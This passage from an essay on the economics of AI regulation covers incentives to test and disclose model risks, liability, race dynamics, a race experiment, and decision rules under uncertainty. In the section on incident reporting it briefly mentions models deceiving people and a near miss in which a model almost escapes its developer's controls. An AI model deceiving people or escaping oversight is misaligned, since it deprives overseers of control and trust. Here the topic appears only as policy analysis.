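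Short terms can remove a legislator's incentive to find out whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that restricting a model does him 1 unit of political harm, through lost donations and annoyed employers, while a disaster does him 10 units if he is still in office when it happens. The ratio is the same as society's, so if he were certain to be in office, he would restrict the model whenever the chance that it was dangerous exceeded 10 percent. But if the disaster would take years to appear and he has only a 5 percent chance of still being in office, a dangerous model does him 0.5 units of harm on average. He would then allow the model even if he knew it was dangerous, so even a perfectly accurate test would be worth nothing to him because it could not change his vote.

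This legislator cares only about his career, but most real ones presumably care about the public too. Interviews suggest that lack of time matters as much as career incentives. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews in 2019 and 2020 with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. Several complained of incentives to think short-term. One international civil servant described colleagues at the World Bank and the World Health Organization as "not incentivised to look at risk", because they had to respond to member states, the daily news and agencies competing with them for budgets. But a former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who have no room for anything except the next thing.

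A busy legislator who cares about the risk would welcome a good two-page summary, but one who has nothing to gain from knowing wouldn't read it. Nathan and Hyams can't tell from their interviews which kind is more common, because they found participants through trusted contacts and introductions and interviewed them before ChatGPT was released. People who work on these risks may also find it easier to blame the system than their own arguments.

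When a legislator stays uninformed, outsiders can shape policy through staff. One interviewee said he had persuaded a senior congressional staffer to take certain catastrophic risks more seriously, and had helped the staffer change a small piece of wording in a directive. The change meant the government would spend a significant amount on ethics research. He said the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it. The outcome may have been good, but a lobbyist with worse intentions could have influenced the wording just as easily.

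### Regulators

Regulators have more time for AI than legislators do, and studying it is their job. But it is hard to reward them for doing it well. Tirole (1993) explains in *The Internal Organization of Government* why governments rarely pay officials by results. Agencies have several goals at once, many of which nobody can measure, and there is often no similar agency to compare them with. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and no contract could spell out what "reasonable" means in every situation. An AI regulator's main achievement might be preventing a disaster, but it would be hard to tell whether the disaster would have happened without the regulator.

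Without such pay, officials work partly for re-election, promotion, or a later job in the private sector, so what they learn depends on what they expect to be blamed or praised for. Suppose a regulator would take the full blame for a disaster, a personal loss of 100, but would feel only 1 of the 10 that a restriction costs, because companies and their customers bear the rest. The regulator's threshold for restricting the model is then 1 percent instead of 10. A test is worth at most 1 to the regulator, since restricting the model costs them only 1 and removes all danger of blame. At a well-informed credence of 8 percent, the regulator would restrict the model and refuse to spend 2 on a test that would save society 9.2.

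Fear of blame can also make regulators permissive. A regulator whose government wants to attract AI companies may fear being blamed for slowing growth more than being blamed when something goes wrong. Such a regulator will allow nearly everything, so it too will have little use for tests. Which kind of blame AI regulators fear more isn't obvious and probably varies between countries.

Legislatures and courts can give officials more reason to test by changing what happens without a test. *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law* (Stephenson, 2008) considers a court that forbids an agency to act unless it has supporting evidence. Suppose such a rule applies to the alarmed official, who thinks the model is 95 percent likely to be dangerous. The official now has to allow the model unless a test shows that it is dangerous. The expected loss is 95 without a test and 9.5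 with a perfect one, so the test is worth 85.5 to the official, compared with 0.5 before the rule.

This rule gives the sceptic no reason to look for evidence, because the sceptic wanted to allow the model anyway. To change that, the law would have to forbid allowing the model without a clean result. The sceptic would then have to either accept a restriction and lose 10, or run the test and expect to lose 0.1, so the test would be worth 9.9. A burden of proof therefore motivates people to look for evidence mainly when they want to do something the law forbids without it.

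However, such a rule can force bad decisions once the evidence is in. If the regulator who started at 50 percent gets a clean result from the test that errs one time in five, the estimated chance of danger is still 20 percent, twice the threshold, but a rule that requires proof of danger would make the regulator allow the model. Stephenson sees this as a general trade-off between getting officials to collect information and letting them make the best use of it. He also considers requiring the research but leaving the official free to decide whatever it shows. That avoids forcing the decision, though an official who has already decided might run the cheapest test that satisfies the rule.

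### Disagreement as a reason to look

People who see no need to check their own beliefs may still work hard to change someone else's. Neither the alarmed official nor the sceptic at 1 percent would test the model to inform their own decision. But suppose the sceptic is a minister and the official is the minister's adviser. The adviser expects the minister to allow the model and puts the expected loss at 95, which a perfect test would reduce to 9.5. The adviser would therefore value the test at 85.5, the same as under the burden of proof. If they swapped jobs, the sceptic would value a test at 9.9.

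*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) develops this idea in a more general model. A decision-maker and an adviser both want a decision that fits the facts, but they disagree about what the facts are. The adviser can work to find evidence and can hide it, but can't fake it. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size.

Suppose a minister thinks the right strictness for AI rules is 2 on a ten-point scale, an adviser thinks it is 6, and the loss from a wrong choice is the square of the error. Without evidence, the adviser expects the minister to be wrong by 4, a loss of 16. If the evidence would deserve as much weight as their earlier opinions, the adviser expects it to point to 6 and move the minister halfway, to 4. The error would then be 2 and the loss 4, so persuasion alone is worth 12 to the adviser. It would be worth 3 if they had started only 2 points apart, and nothing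 if they had agreed.

Advisers with strong opinions also search for evidence partly to avoid looking as if they have something to hide. If a minister knows that an adviser favours strict rules and the adviser reports finding nothing, the minister will suspect that the adviser found reassuring evidence and hid it. The minister will then choose even looser rules.

An adviser who disagrees with the minister looks harder for evidence but reveals less of what turns up. Che and Kartik show that a small disagreement is still better than none, because it leads to noticeably more effort and almost no concealment. They also find that the motive to gather evidence in order to persuade depends on a sincere disagreement about the facts. An adviser who shares the minister's view of the facts and merely wants looser rules has no reason to expect the evidence to move the minister in that direction.

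Their result doesn't contradict the regulator example, because their adviser and minister hold different beliefs but are equally sure of them. The problem returns when the minister is nearly certain. Suppose the minister puts the risk at 1 percent and the test errs one time in five. A positive result raises that estimate to just under 4 percent, and the minister still allows the model, so the adviser gains nothing by running the test. Disagreement encourages research only if the decision-maker might be persuaded, or if the test is accurate enough to convince someone who is nearly certain.

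Economists disagree about how much power to give the person who collects the evidence. Che and Kartik argue against letting the adviser decide, because advisers with the final say have nobody to persuade. Philippe Aghion and Tirole had earlier concluded that people put more effort into learning if they have real authority over the decision. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued similarly that civil servants will develop expertise if they care about policy and the legislature gives them room to use what they learn. Both effects could be real. An AI institute that disagrees with its minister may do more research if it has to persuade the minister, but it may give up if it expects the minister to ignore it.

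### Paying both sides

If one-sided people search harder, a government could deliberately appoint them. Courts already work this way, with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each argue one side. Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that such a system can produce more information than a neutral investigator would.

In Tirole's simple version of the argument, a government can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. An investigator can look for evidence for A and evidence for B. If the investigator finds both, they cancel out and the government keeps the status quo, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. The government can base the investigator's reward only on the decision, because it is hard to write a contract that describes good evidence in advance.

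Suppose each search succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the investigator gets a bonus if the government changes policy in either direction. Searching only for evidence in favour of A gives a 60 percent chance of the bonus. Searching for evidence on both sides gives a 48 percent chance, because the policy changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search doubles the work and lowers the chance of a bonus, so a sensible investigator won't do it.

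The government can solve this problem by hiring two advocates and paying one a bonus if it chooses A and the other a bonus if it chooses B. Each then has a reason to search whatever the other does. Each wins 24 percent of the time, so a bonus of a little over four times the cost of searching is enough to make searching worthwhile. For AI, the government could pay one team to show that a model is dangerous and another to show that it is safe. Tirole points out that ministries already work somewhat like this, with a ministry of industry that promotes industry and a ministry of the environment that defends the environment.

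Advocates also conceal evidence that hurts their side. If one side hides such evidence and the other finds nothing, the government may keep its current policy when it should change it. Because AI capabilities change within months, keeping current policy too often could be a serious mistake.

Competition among experts can reduce the effort they put into finding information. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) models experts who search less when they expect others to search more. The economist Robert Dur likewise found that competition made political advisers less willing to produce information. A government that hires a third and a fourth team to study the same AI model might therefore learn less from them than it expects.

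Timing also affects the advocates' effort. If one team finds strong evidence early, the opposing team can no longer win outright and may stop working. The government can keep the losing team working by paying it for a draw, but then it also rewards teams that do nothing. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) proposes letting the advocates search one after the other, as spending ministries and finance ministries do when they prepare a budget. The government can then set the reward for the later search according to what the earlier one found. Searching in sequence costs the government less, but the decision takes longer or rests on less evidence.

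Both advocates also need to be able to search for evidence. The company that built an AI model is the obvious advocate for its safety and already holds most of the evidence, while anyone arguing that the model is dangerous usually has to work from outside the company.

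## Why developers may test and disclose too little

A company that has just trained an AI model can find out more easily than anyone else whether the model is dangerous, but it may not want to know, because it can lose customers if an accurate test shows a danger. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model could only gain from such a test, apart from the price.

### A test before launch

Suppose a developer expects the launch of an untested model to be worth 100. If it tests the model and publishes a clean result, customers trust the model more and the launch is worth 110. If it publishes a result showing that the model is dangerous, the launch is worth 40. There is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and a test that always gives the right answer costs 3.

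If the developer has to publish whatever it finds, testing first leaves it with:

0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 40 − 3 = 93

That is less than 100, so it launches without testing. Even a free test would leave it with only 96. If the developer may keep a bad result to itself, it can launch a dangerous model as though it had never looked:

0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 − 3 = 105

Under the second rule, the developer tests, publishes good results and hides bad ones. Only the developer then learns about the danger, whereas nobody does under the first rule.

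A duty to publish test results discourages developers from testing unless they already think their model is probably safe. A developer under that duty tests only if it puts the chance of danger below 10 percent, while a developer that may withhold its results tests even if it puts the chance as high as 70 percent.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model how firms test and disclose the risks of products in general. Firms can pay to learn how much harm their product does, and testing costs some firms more than others. Firms test more when they may keep the results private, so more favourable results get published. A duty to publish, however, lets buyers avoid products that firms know are dangerous. Either rule can therefore be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple condition that determines which effect is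 larger.

The case for letting developers stay silent about test results is weaker for the worst AI risks. It depends on people benefiting from good news, as when someone learns that a drug is safe and starts taking it. If the danger is that a stranger could use a model to make a pathogen, the public mostly needs the bad news, which a silent developer withholds.

Buyers may not care much about such a danger either, since they are unlikely to be the victims. If published results didn't affect sales, the developer would gain nothing from testing, so under either rule it would skip the test and save the 3.

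### What buyers make of silence

The example assumes that buyers infer nothing when a developer publishes no test result, which favors the developer. Suppose instead that buyers know that half of all developers test and that those developers publish only clean results. Out of 100 similar models, 50 go untested, and 10 of these are dangerous. Of the 50 that developers test, 40 get a published clean result, and the other 10 are dangerous and are sold without a published result. That leaves 60 models with no published result, of which 20 are dangerous. A model with no published result therefore has a one in three chance of being dangerous, rather than one in five.

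If the value of a launch falls in proportion to that chance, a launch with no result is now worth about 87. Testing is worth about 102, so suspicious buyers give the developer a much stronger reason to test. But the developer will still hide a bad result, because 87 is better than 40.

If buyers knew that every developer tested, they would take silence as a sign of danger, and developers would gain little by staying silent. This doesn't happen in Polinsky and Shavell's model because buyers can't tell firms that are withholding bad results from firms that never tested. An honest firm that hasn't tested would like to prove it, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a company doesn't know something. A government can at least compel people to testify about what the company knows.

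Buyers' suspicion of silence doesn't encourage testing if developers must publish every result, because silence then means only that a developer didn't test. Buyers would value the untested launch at the average of the two outcomes, 96, which is still better than 93. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms still benefit from testing under such a duty, because they can set a better price once they know the risk. So in practice, a duty to publish may reduce testing without ending it.

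### When publishing needs a duty to test

The obvious remedy is to require both testing and disclosure. The developer in the example would then earn 93, and everyone would learn the result. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose wouldn't discourage testing if the government could also regulate testing perfectly. But regulators don't know enough to do that, and the US testing rules Polinsky and Shavell cite are quite narrow. Bicycle makers have to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic.

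An AI developer under a similar duty has a reason to choose a bad test. If buyers can't judge the test's quality, one that misses half of all dangers leaves the developer with 100 rather than 93, and one that never finds any leaves it with 107.

So far we have assumed that a developer that finds a danger can only publish it or hide it. Often the developer could also fix the problem and then publish a clean result, and its choice depends on how much the fix would cost.

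| Cost of fixing the danger | If the developer may stay silent | If it must publish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tests and fixes | Tests and fixes |
| 15 | Tests and hides | Tests and fixes |
| 50 | Tests and hides | Doesn't test |

A duty to publish works well on its own when the fix costs between 10 and 35. Below 10, the developer would fix the danger even without the duty, and above 35 it would rather not find out about the danger. A filter that blocks certain requests is probably cheap enough, but retraining a whole model may not be. The case for adding a duty to test is therefore strongest for dangers that developers don't yet know how to fix.

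### Making the developer pay

A developer would have more reason to look for harms if it had to pay for them. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) and a companion article by Shavell and Louis Kaplow found that this rule leads firms to acquire the amount of information that is best for society. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises both articles and points out that they assume firms don't mind risk and have no insurance.

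Suppose launching a dangerous model does 150 of harm, and the developer has to pay for all of it. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to worry about the risk, so every launch is worth 110 before damages. Launching untested is then worth 110 − 0.2 × 150 = 80. Testing first, and withdrawing the model if it is dangerous, is worth 0.8 × 110 − 3 = 85. So the developer tests, and doesn't mind whether it has to publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell likewise find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent under strict liability.

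But the threat of damages encourages testing only if the developer can pay them. If it can lose at most 100 before going bankrupt, a dangerous launch still earns it 10, so it would launch whatever the test found. Testing is then worth 87 and not testing 90, so it would not test. Damages from a catastrophe that killed millions would far exceed any company's assets, so the threat of having to pay them is weakest as a reason to test for the worst disasters.

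Insurance can also make ignorance attractive. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can insure at a price based on the average risk. If it finds out first, it may face much higher costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a cautious company may therefore prefer not to know, even if the information is free. They cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors had to pay with their own money. Insurers can punish carelessness by raising premiums after a claim, but that won't do much to prevent a disaster that happens only once.

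Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Kaplow and Shavell thought this could give companies too much reason to seek information, because a company that knows the standard can meet it and avoid liability. Shavell found that the effect depends partly on whether the court can blame a company for failing to investigate. If it can, the rule works somewhat like a duty to test, but a court may struggle to judge whether a test that nobody ran would have been worth running. Investigating a danger also creates records that a lawyer can later use against the developer, which gives it a reason not to investigate.

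### Racing toward a shared loss

Testing also takes time. In the first example, the developer that can stay silent gains 5 from testing, so it won't test if the delay reduces its payoff by more than 5. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition weakens the usual reasons for making products safe, because it rewards companies for moving faster. They concede that being first may not be worth much, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Their argument therefore applies only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

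Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the argument about competition furthest. Tan models two players racing to deploy AGI, and either of them could cause a disaster that hurts both equally. Suppose the winner takes everything. The prize is worth *V*, the chance that the AGI is safe is π, deploying it costs *I*, and a disaster would cost each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

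Going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Each player prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster. For example, suppose the prize is 30, the cost of deploying is 10, the chance of safety is 80 percent and the disaster is 100. Going first then has an expected value of −6, and letting the rival go first has an expected value of −20. Both players would rather deploy, although each expects to lose by it. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region". With a disaster of 1,000 instead, the two values are −186 and −200, still 14 apart.

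Safety tests are of little use to a player in this race. A test showing that a disaster would be ten times worse wouldn't change the player's decision about whether to deploy, and one showing that a disaster is more likely would change it only if the chance of a safe outcome fell below one in three. Below that threshold, going first is no longer worth the cost of deployment.

The pressure to go first grows if each developer thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a developer puts the chance of safety at 80 percent for its own system and 70 percent for its rival's. Going first is then better by 24 units if a disaster would do 100 units of harm, and by 114 if it would do 1,000. Among developers who believe they are safer than their rivals, those who expect a disaster to do the most harm therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan cites remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and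 xAI that justify competing on roughly these grounds. All three may sincerely believe their own company is the safest, but at least two of them must be wrong.

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy if the first player waits. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that neither player gains or loses anything if both do. The size of the disaster then matters a great deal. With a disaster of 100, the first player should wait if the chance that the rival waits is above 70 percent. With a disaster of 1,000, a 7 percent chance is enough. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon, using an earlier model of the stage before a race begins, found that mutual restraint can last if the disaster is severe enough.

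The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In the same example, if the runner-up could expect 30 percent of the prize, each player would rather come second. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize, along with making whoever deploys liable for the damage. Today's AI companies sell similar products side by side, which looks more like a market with a runner-up than like Tan's race. The winner might take nearly everything with AGI, but the model can't show this because Tan assumes it from the start. Tan also expects that smaller disasters won't slow the race. If a leading developer stopped work after an accident, that would be evidence against this.

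### What developers know about each other

More information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied the role of information in international technology races. An invented example shows why information can have either effect. Suppose winning is worth 100. A developer that skips testing is certain to win but expects to lose 30 to accidents, leaving it with 70. If it tests, it avoids the accidents but loses everything if its rival is close behind. The developer therefore does better to test if it learns that its rival is far behind, and to skip testing if it learns that its rival is close.

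If the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is close, testing is worth 80, so it tests. If it could see the rival's progress, it would skip testing in the one case in five where the rival is close, which makes accidents more likely. If the developer instead starts out thinking the chance is 50 percent, testing is worth only 50, so it never tests. Seeing the rival's progress would then lead it to test half the time. Information about a rival's progress therefore raises the risk of accidents when developers feel safely ahead, and lowers it when they wrongly fear that the rival is about to catch up.

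A report on what a model can do also shows rivals how far its developer has got, which complicates disclosure. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers share details of current and planned training only with governments, but share information about risks and safeguards with both governments and other developers. They admit that these two kinds of information overlap. A test result showing that a model can plan a cyberattack warns of a risk, but it also reveals to competitors that the model is good at planning.

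### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paired them. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

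A winner could lose everything, and the chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect about 61 in the 10 percent group and about 7 in the 90 percent group.

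Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were common in every group, including the one where they were most likely to end in ruin.

The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

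The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. If both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048). In another version, which left out each player's first choice, the difference was a little smaller and not statistically significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their opponent played safe, those who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish cause and effect.

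Players who fell behind may have chosen unsafe development because of the game's rules rather than a fear of falling behind. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for unsafe development and risk nothing. A trailing AI company that released a dangerous model, by contrast, could still face lawsuits and lose customers.

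The experiment also doesn't test Tan's model, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every player had a rival, so there is no comparison with people who faced no competition. The experiment does provide some evidence that people match an opponent's risky choices, which fits much of the research on repeated games. But a company makes such decisions over months, with lawyers, investors and safety staff who disagree. This could make it more careful than a stranger playing online for a small payment. It could also be less careful, because it stands to gain billions of dollars while other people bear much of the risk.

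### Reasons to test and tell

Companies also sell more than one product, so a developer caught hiding a danger can lose future business. In the first example, the developer gains 60 by hiding the danger, because it earns 100 instead of 40. If exposure would lose it 200 in future business, it would publish the danger when it thought the chance of exposure was above 30 percent. Askell and colleagues likewise expect companies to take more care if they have to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

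Staff can raise the chance of exposure, and many of them care about what they are building. Askell and colleagues treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they describe this assumption as a worst case and warn that it could become self-fulfilling. Staff pressure has limits, though. Tan recounts that several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 because they thought release schedules were taking priority over safety, and that the company disbanded the team that had worked on controlling much more capable systems. The public learned something from their departure, but the company lost the people most likely to object to the next launch.

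Developers do publish a good deal, some of it unflattering. Many release a system card with a new model, which describes what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. They don't always hide bad news. In 2025, several admitted that their new models might help novices develop biological weapons. They may have been willing to admit this because the extra safeguards were easy enough to add. A warning about a model's dangerous abilities also advertises its abilities in general, which may make developers more willing to publish it.

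Kolt and colleagues suggest another reward, which is to share developers' risk reports only with those that report their own risks. In the first example, the developer earns 93 if it tests and reports everything and 105 if it tests and reports only good news. Its rivals' reports would therefore have to be worth more than 12 to make full reporting the better choice. They could be worth that much if a rival has found a flaw that affects everyone's models, but a developer that believes it is well ahead may not expect to learn much from them.

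### How complete the reports are

Kolt and colleagues' list of what developers should report is a useful standard for complete disclosure. It includes the results of safety tests by the company and by outsiders, before and after release. It also covers accidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities such as deceiving people, and occasions when the company's own safety procedures failed or nobody followed them. In 2024 the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini already reported some of this. Several of the proposal's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, so they would know what a developer could provide.

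The public record of accidents was much less complete than that list. The AI Incident Database had more than 2,000 reports by then, but it covered only harm that had already happened. It left out newly discovered weaknesses and near misses, such as a model almost escaping its developer's controls.

The secrecy described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers much of the information that Kolt and colleagues ask for, including internal test results. Even a thorough system card for a public model may leave out the company's most dangerous system, because companies' internal systems are more capable than their public ones. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker.

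Counting the test results that developers publish can also mislead. Suppose one company runs five tests and publishes all five results, including a bad one. Another runs thirty and publishes only the twenty that went well. The second company's system card has four times as many results, none of them bad, so a customer would probably choose its model. Someone would need access to the company's internal records to find the ten missing results.

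## Rules for deciding before the evidence is in

A regulator usually has to decide about an AI model without knowing everything its developer knows. The regulator from the earlier example can restrict the model, allow it, or pay 2 for a test that always gives the right answer and then choose. The table shows what each choice costs society.

| Choice | Cost if dangerous | Cost if safe | Worst regret |
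|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Restrict | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test, then choose | 12 | 2 | 2 |

Regret is the difference between the loss a choice causes and the loss the best choice would have caused. If a model is dangerous, the best choice is to restrict it, which causes a loss of 10. Allowing it causes a loss of 100, so the regret is 90. Testing it first causes a loss of 12, so the regret is 2.

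A regulator who minimises expected cost needs a probability. In the earlier example, testing has the lowest expected cost if the chance of danger is between about 2.2 and 80 percent. A regulator who follows minimax regret doesn't need a probability and chooses testing, because it has the smallest worst-case regret. A very cautious regulator who compares only worst-case costs will restrict the model without testing it, because restricting costs at most 10 and testing can cost 12.

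Ignoring probabilities can be expensive. Suppose a regulator faces a thousand models, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous. Under minimax regret, the regulator tests them all, which costs 2,000 and on average catches one dangerous model, saving 90. So the rule is attractive when the regulator has no idea of the probability, but wasteful when there is good reason to think it is tiny.

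### If the loss is wrong or the test is late

Regulators may misjudge the size of the disaster as well as its probability. If a dangerous model would do 1,000 of damage rather than 100, testing beats allowing whenever the chance of danger is above 0.2 percent. If it would do only 20, the chance has to be above 20 percent. Testing beats restricting below 80 percent in every case, because neither a perfect test nor a restriction lets a dangerous model through. The minimax regret choice is even less sensitive to the amount of damage, since testing remains the best choice as long as a dangerous model would do more than 12.

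If the test makes mistakes, the regulator again needs to know how bad the disaster could be. With a loss of 100, following the test's result risks more regret than restricting the model if the test misses more than about 9 percent of dangerous models. With a loss of 1,000, that threshold falls below 1 percent. The regulator may therefore do better to restrict the model until somebody builds a better test.

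If a test takes time, the regulator also has to decide whether to keep the model on sale until the result arrives. Suppose the test takes a tenth of the period the decision covers, and any harm or benefit is spread evenly over that period. The worst regret is 11 if the model stays on sale during the test, which is more than for a simple restriction, and 3 if the regulator holds the model back. To minimize expected cost, the regulator should keep the model on sale during the test if the chance of danger is between about 2.5 and 10 percent, and hold it back if the chance is between 10 and about 78 percent.

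### The precautionary principle

People who want to hold models back often appeal to the precautionary principle. The Namibian's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* describes it as slowing down and learning more if an activity could cause irreparable harm. Its example is a March 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but no noticeable pause followed.

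The precautionary principle has a mild and a strict version. The mild version says governments may act before they have scientific certainty, which anyone who minimises expected loss accepts. The strict version requires developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. Suppose they must prove it "beyond a reasonable doubt", meaning that the chance the model is dangerous is below 1 percent. If the regulator initially puts that chance at 50 percent and uses a test that is wrong one time in five, the model must pass the test four times in a row, assuming the errors are independent. A safe model has only a 41 percent chance of doing so, so the rule would block most safe models.

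Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, object that strict rules may drive development to countries with less oversight and delay the benefits of AI. They add that the principle gives governments little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks it is meant to address. The first objection is the most serious for someone who fears a catastrophe. If a national pause could let a more reckless developer abroad take the lead, both pausing and not pausing could end in disaster, so comparing worst cases no longer helps the regulator choose.

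### Harm that nobody can undo

The precautionary principle makes more sense when a decision is irreversible. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if people expect to learn more later, keeping a choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They wrote about decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness, but the argument also applies to AI.

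Suppose the regulator's problem is split into two equal periods. In each period, a safe model brings a benefit of 10 and a dangerous one does net harm of 90, so if the regulator will learn nothing more, the threshold for release is still 10 percent. Now suppose a laboratory will find out by the end of the first period whether the model is dangerous. A regulator who puts the chance of danger at 8 percent expects an immediate, irreversible release to be worth 4 over the two periods. Waiting, and then releasing the model only if it is safe, has an expected value of 9.2. The regulator should therefore wait, even though releasing the model now would be better than never releasing it. The chance to learn first lowers the threshold for an irreversible release from 10 to about 5.3 percent.

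Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is, and the best policy is to adopt it gradually, typically slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it turns out to be harmful. They also find that when firms don't bear all the damage, applying the same regulation to every sector helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that an earlier version of the paper recommended a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

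The case for delay depends on society learning about the risks without using the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms come to light only once people use AI. If use is the only way to learn and the regulator can withdraw the model later, even a fairly pessimistic regulator should release it. At a 15 percent chance of danger, the first period has an expected loss of 5, but the second has an expected gain of 8.5, because the regulator will then continue only with a safe model. The table applies Gans's approach to the regulator example, assuming that the laboratory or a full release always reveals the truth. (The limit of 18 percent follows from his expected payoffs. His own formula for it has a sign error.)

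| How the regulator learns | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory, over one period | Release fully below 10 percent | Release fully below 5.3 percent |
| Only from use | Release fully below 18 percent | Release fully below 5.3 percent, partly up to about 12 percent |

Different AI risks belong in different parts of this table. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which may demotivate students but also offer them personal tuition. Researchers can't find out in a laboratory how teachers and pupils will adapt, but a school can stop using it. Researchers can study before release whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, but nobody can undo an epidemic. If the developer publishes the model itself for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies either. A single policy of faster or slower adoption for all AI would therefore be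 wrong for some of these risks.

Gans also assumes that a period of use without visible harm is evidence of safety. It is, but the evidence can be weak. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. If a shuttle had a 10 percent chance of failing on each launch, it would still survive nine launches 39 percent of the time.

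Governments can also spend money to limit the damage from AI, for example on better cybersecurity or support for people who lose their jobs. In Gans's model, this spending partly replaces learning from early use, because a regulator who can contain the damage has less need to find out about it quickly.

### Why a tax can fail

Even if the regulator knows what it wants, it still has to get the developer to do it. Economists often propose taxing a harmful product by the damage it does to others, so that the producer takes that damage into account. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows why such a tax may not work when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe what they believe.

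Suppose the regulator thinks a model has a 25 percent chance of being dangerous, while its developer thinks the chance is 2 percent. Releasing the model to everyone earns the developer 10 per period, and a dangerous model does 100 of damage. If the developer has to pay for the damage afterwards, it expects to pay only 2, so it releases the model. The regulator expects damage of 25 and would not have released the model.

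The regulator can instead charge the expected damage of 25 in advance. Then no developer, whatever its beliefs, will release the model to everyone. But trying the model on a limited group of users, which Guerreiro and colleagues call beta testing, may still be worthwhile, and the regulator has to set the tax so that the developer chooses a trial of the right size.

Suppose a trial on a share *x* of the population reveals the truth with probability √*x*. If *G* is the expected gain from knowing the truth in the next period, and *C* is the expected net cost of exposing everyone now, the best trial has size

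*x* = (*G* / 2*C*)²

The regulator's *G* is 7.5 because the model has a 75 percent chance of being safe and worth 10. Its *C* is 15, the expected damage of 25 minus the benefit of 10. The best trial therefore covers 6.25 percent of the population. With the tax, the developer's *C* is also 15, but the developer is almost certain that the trial will go well, so its *G* is 9.8 and it tests on 10.7 percent.

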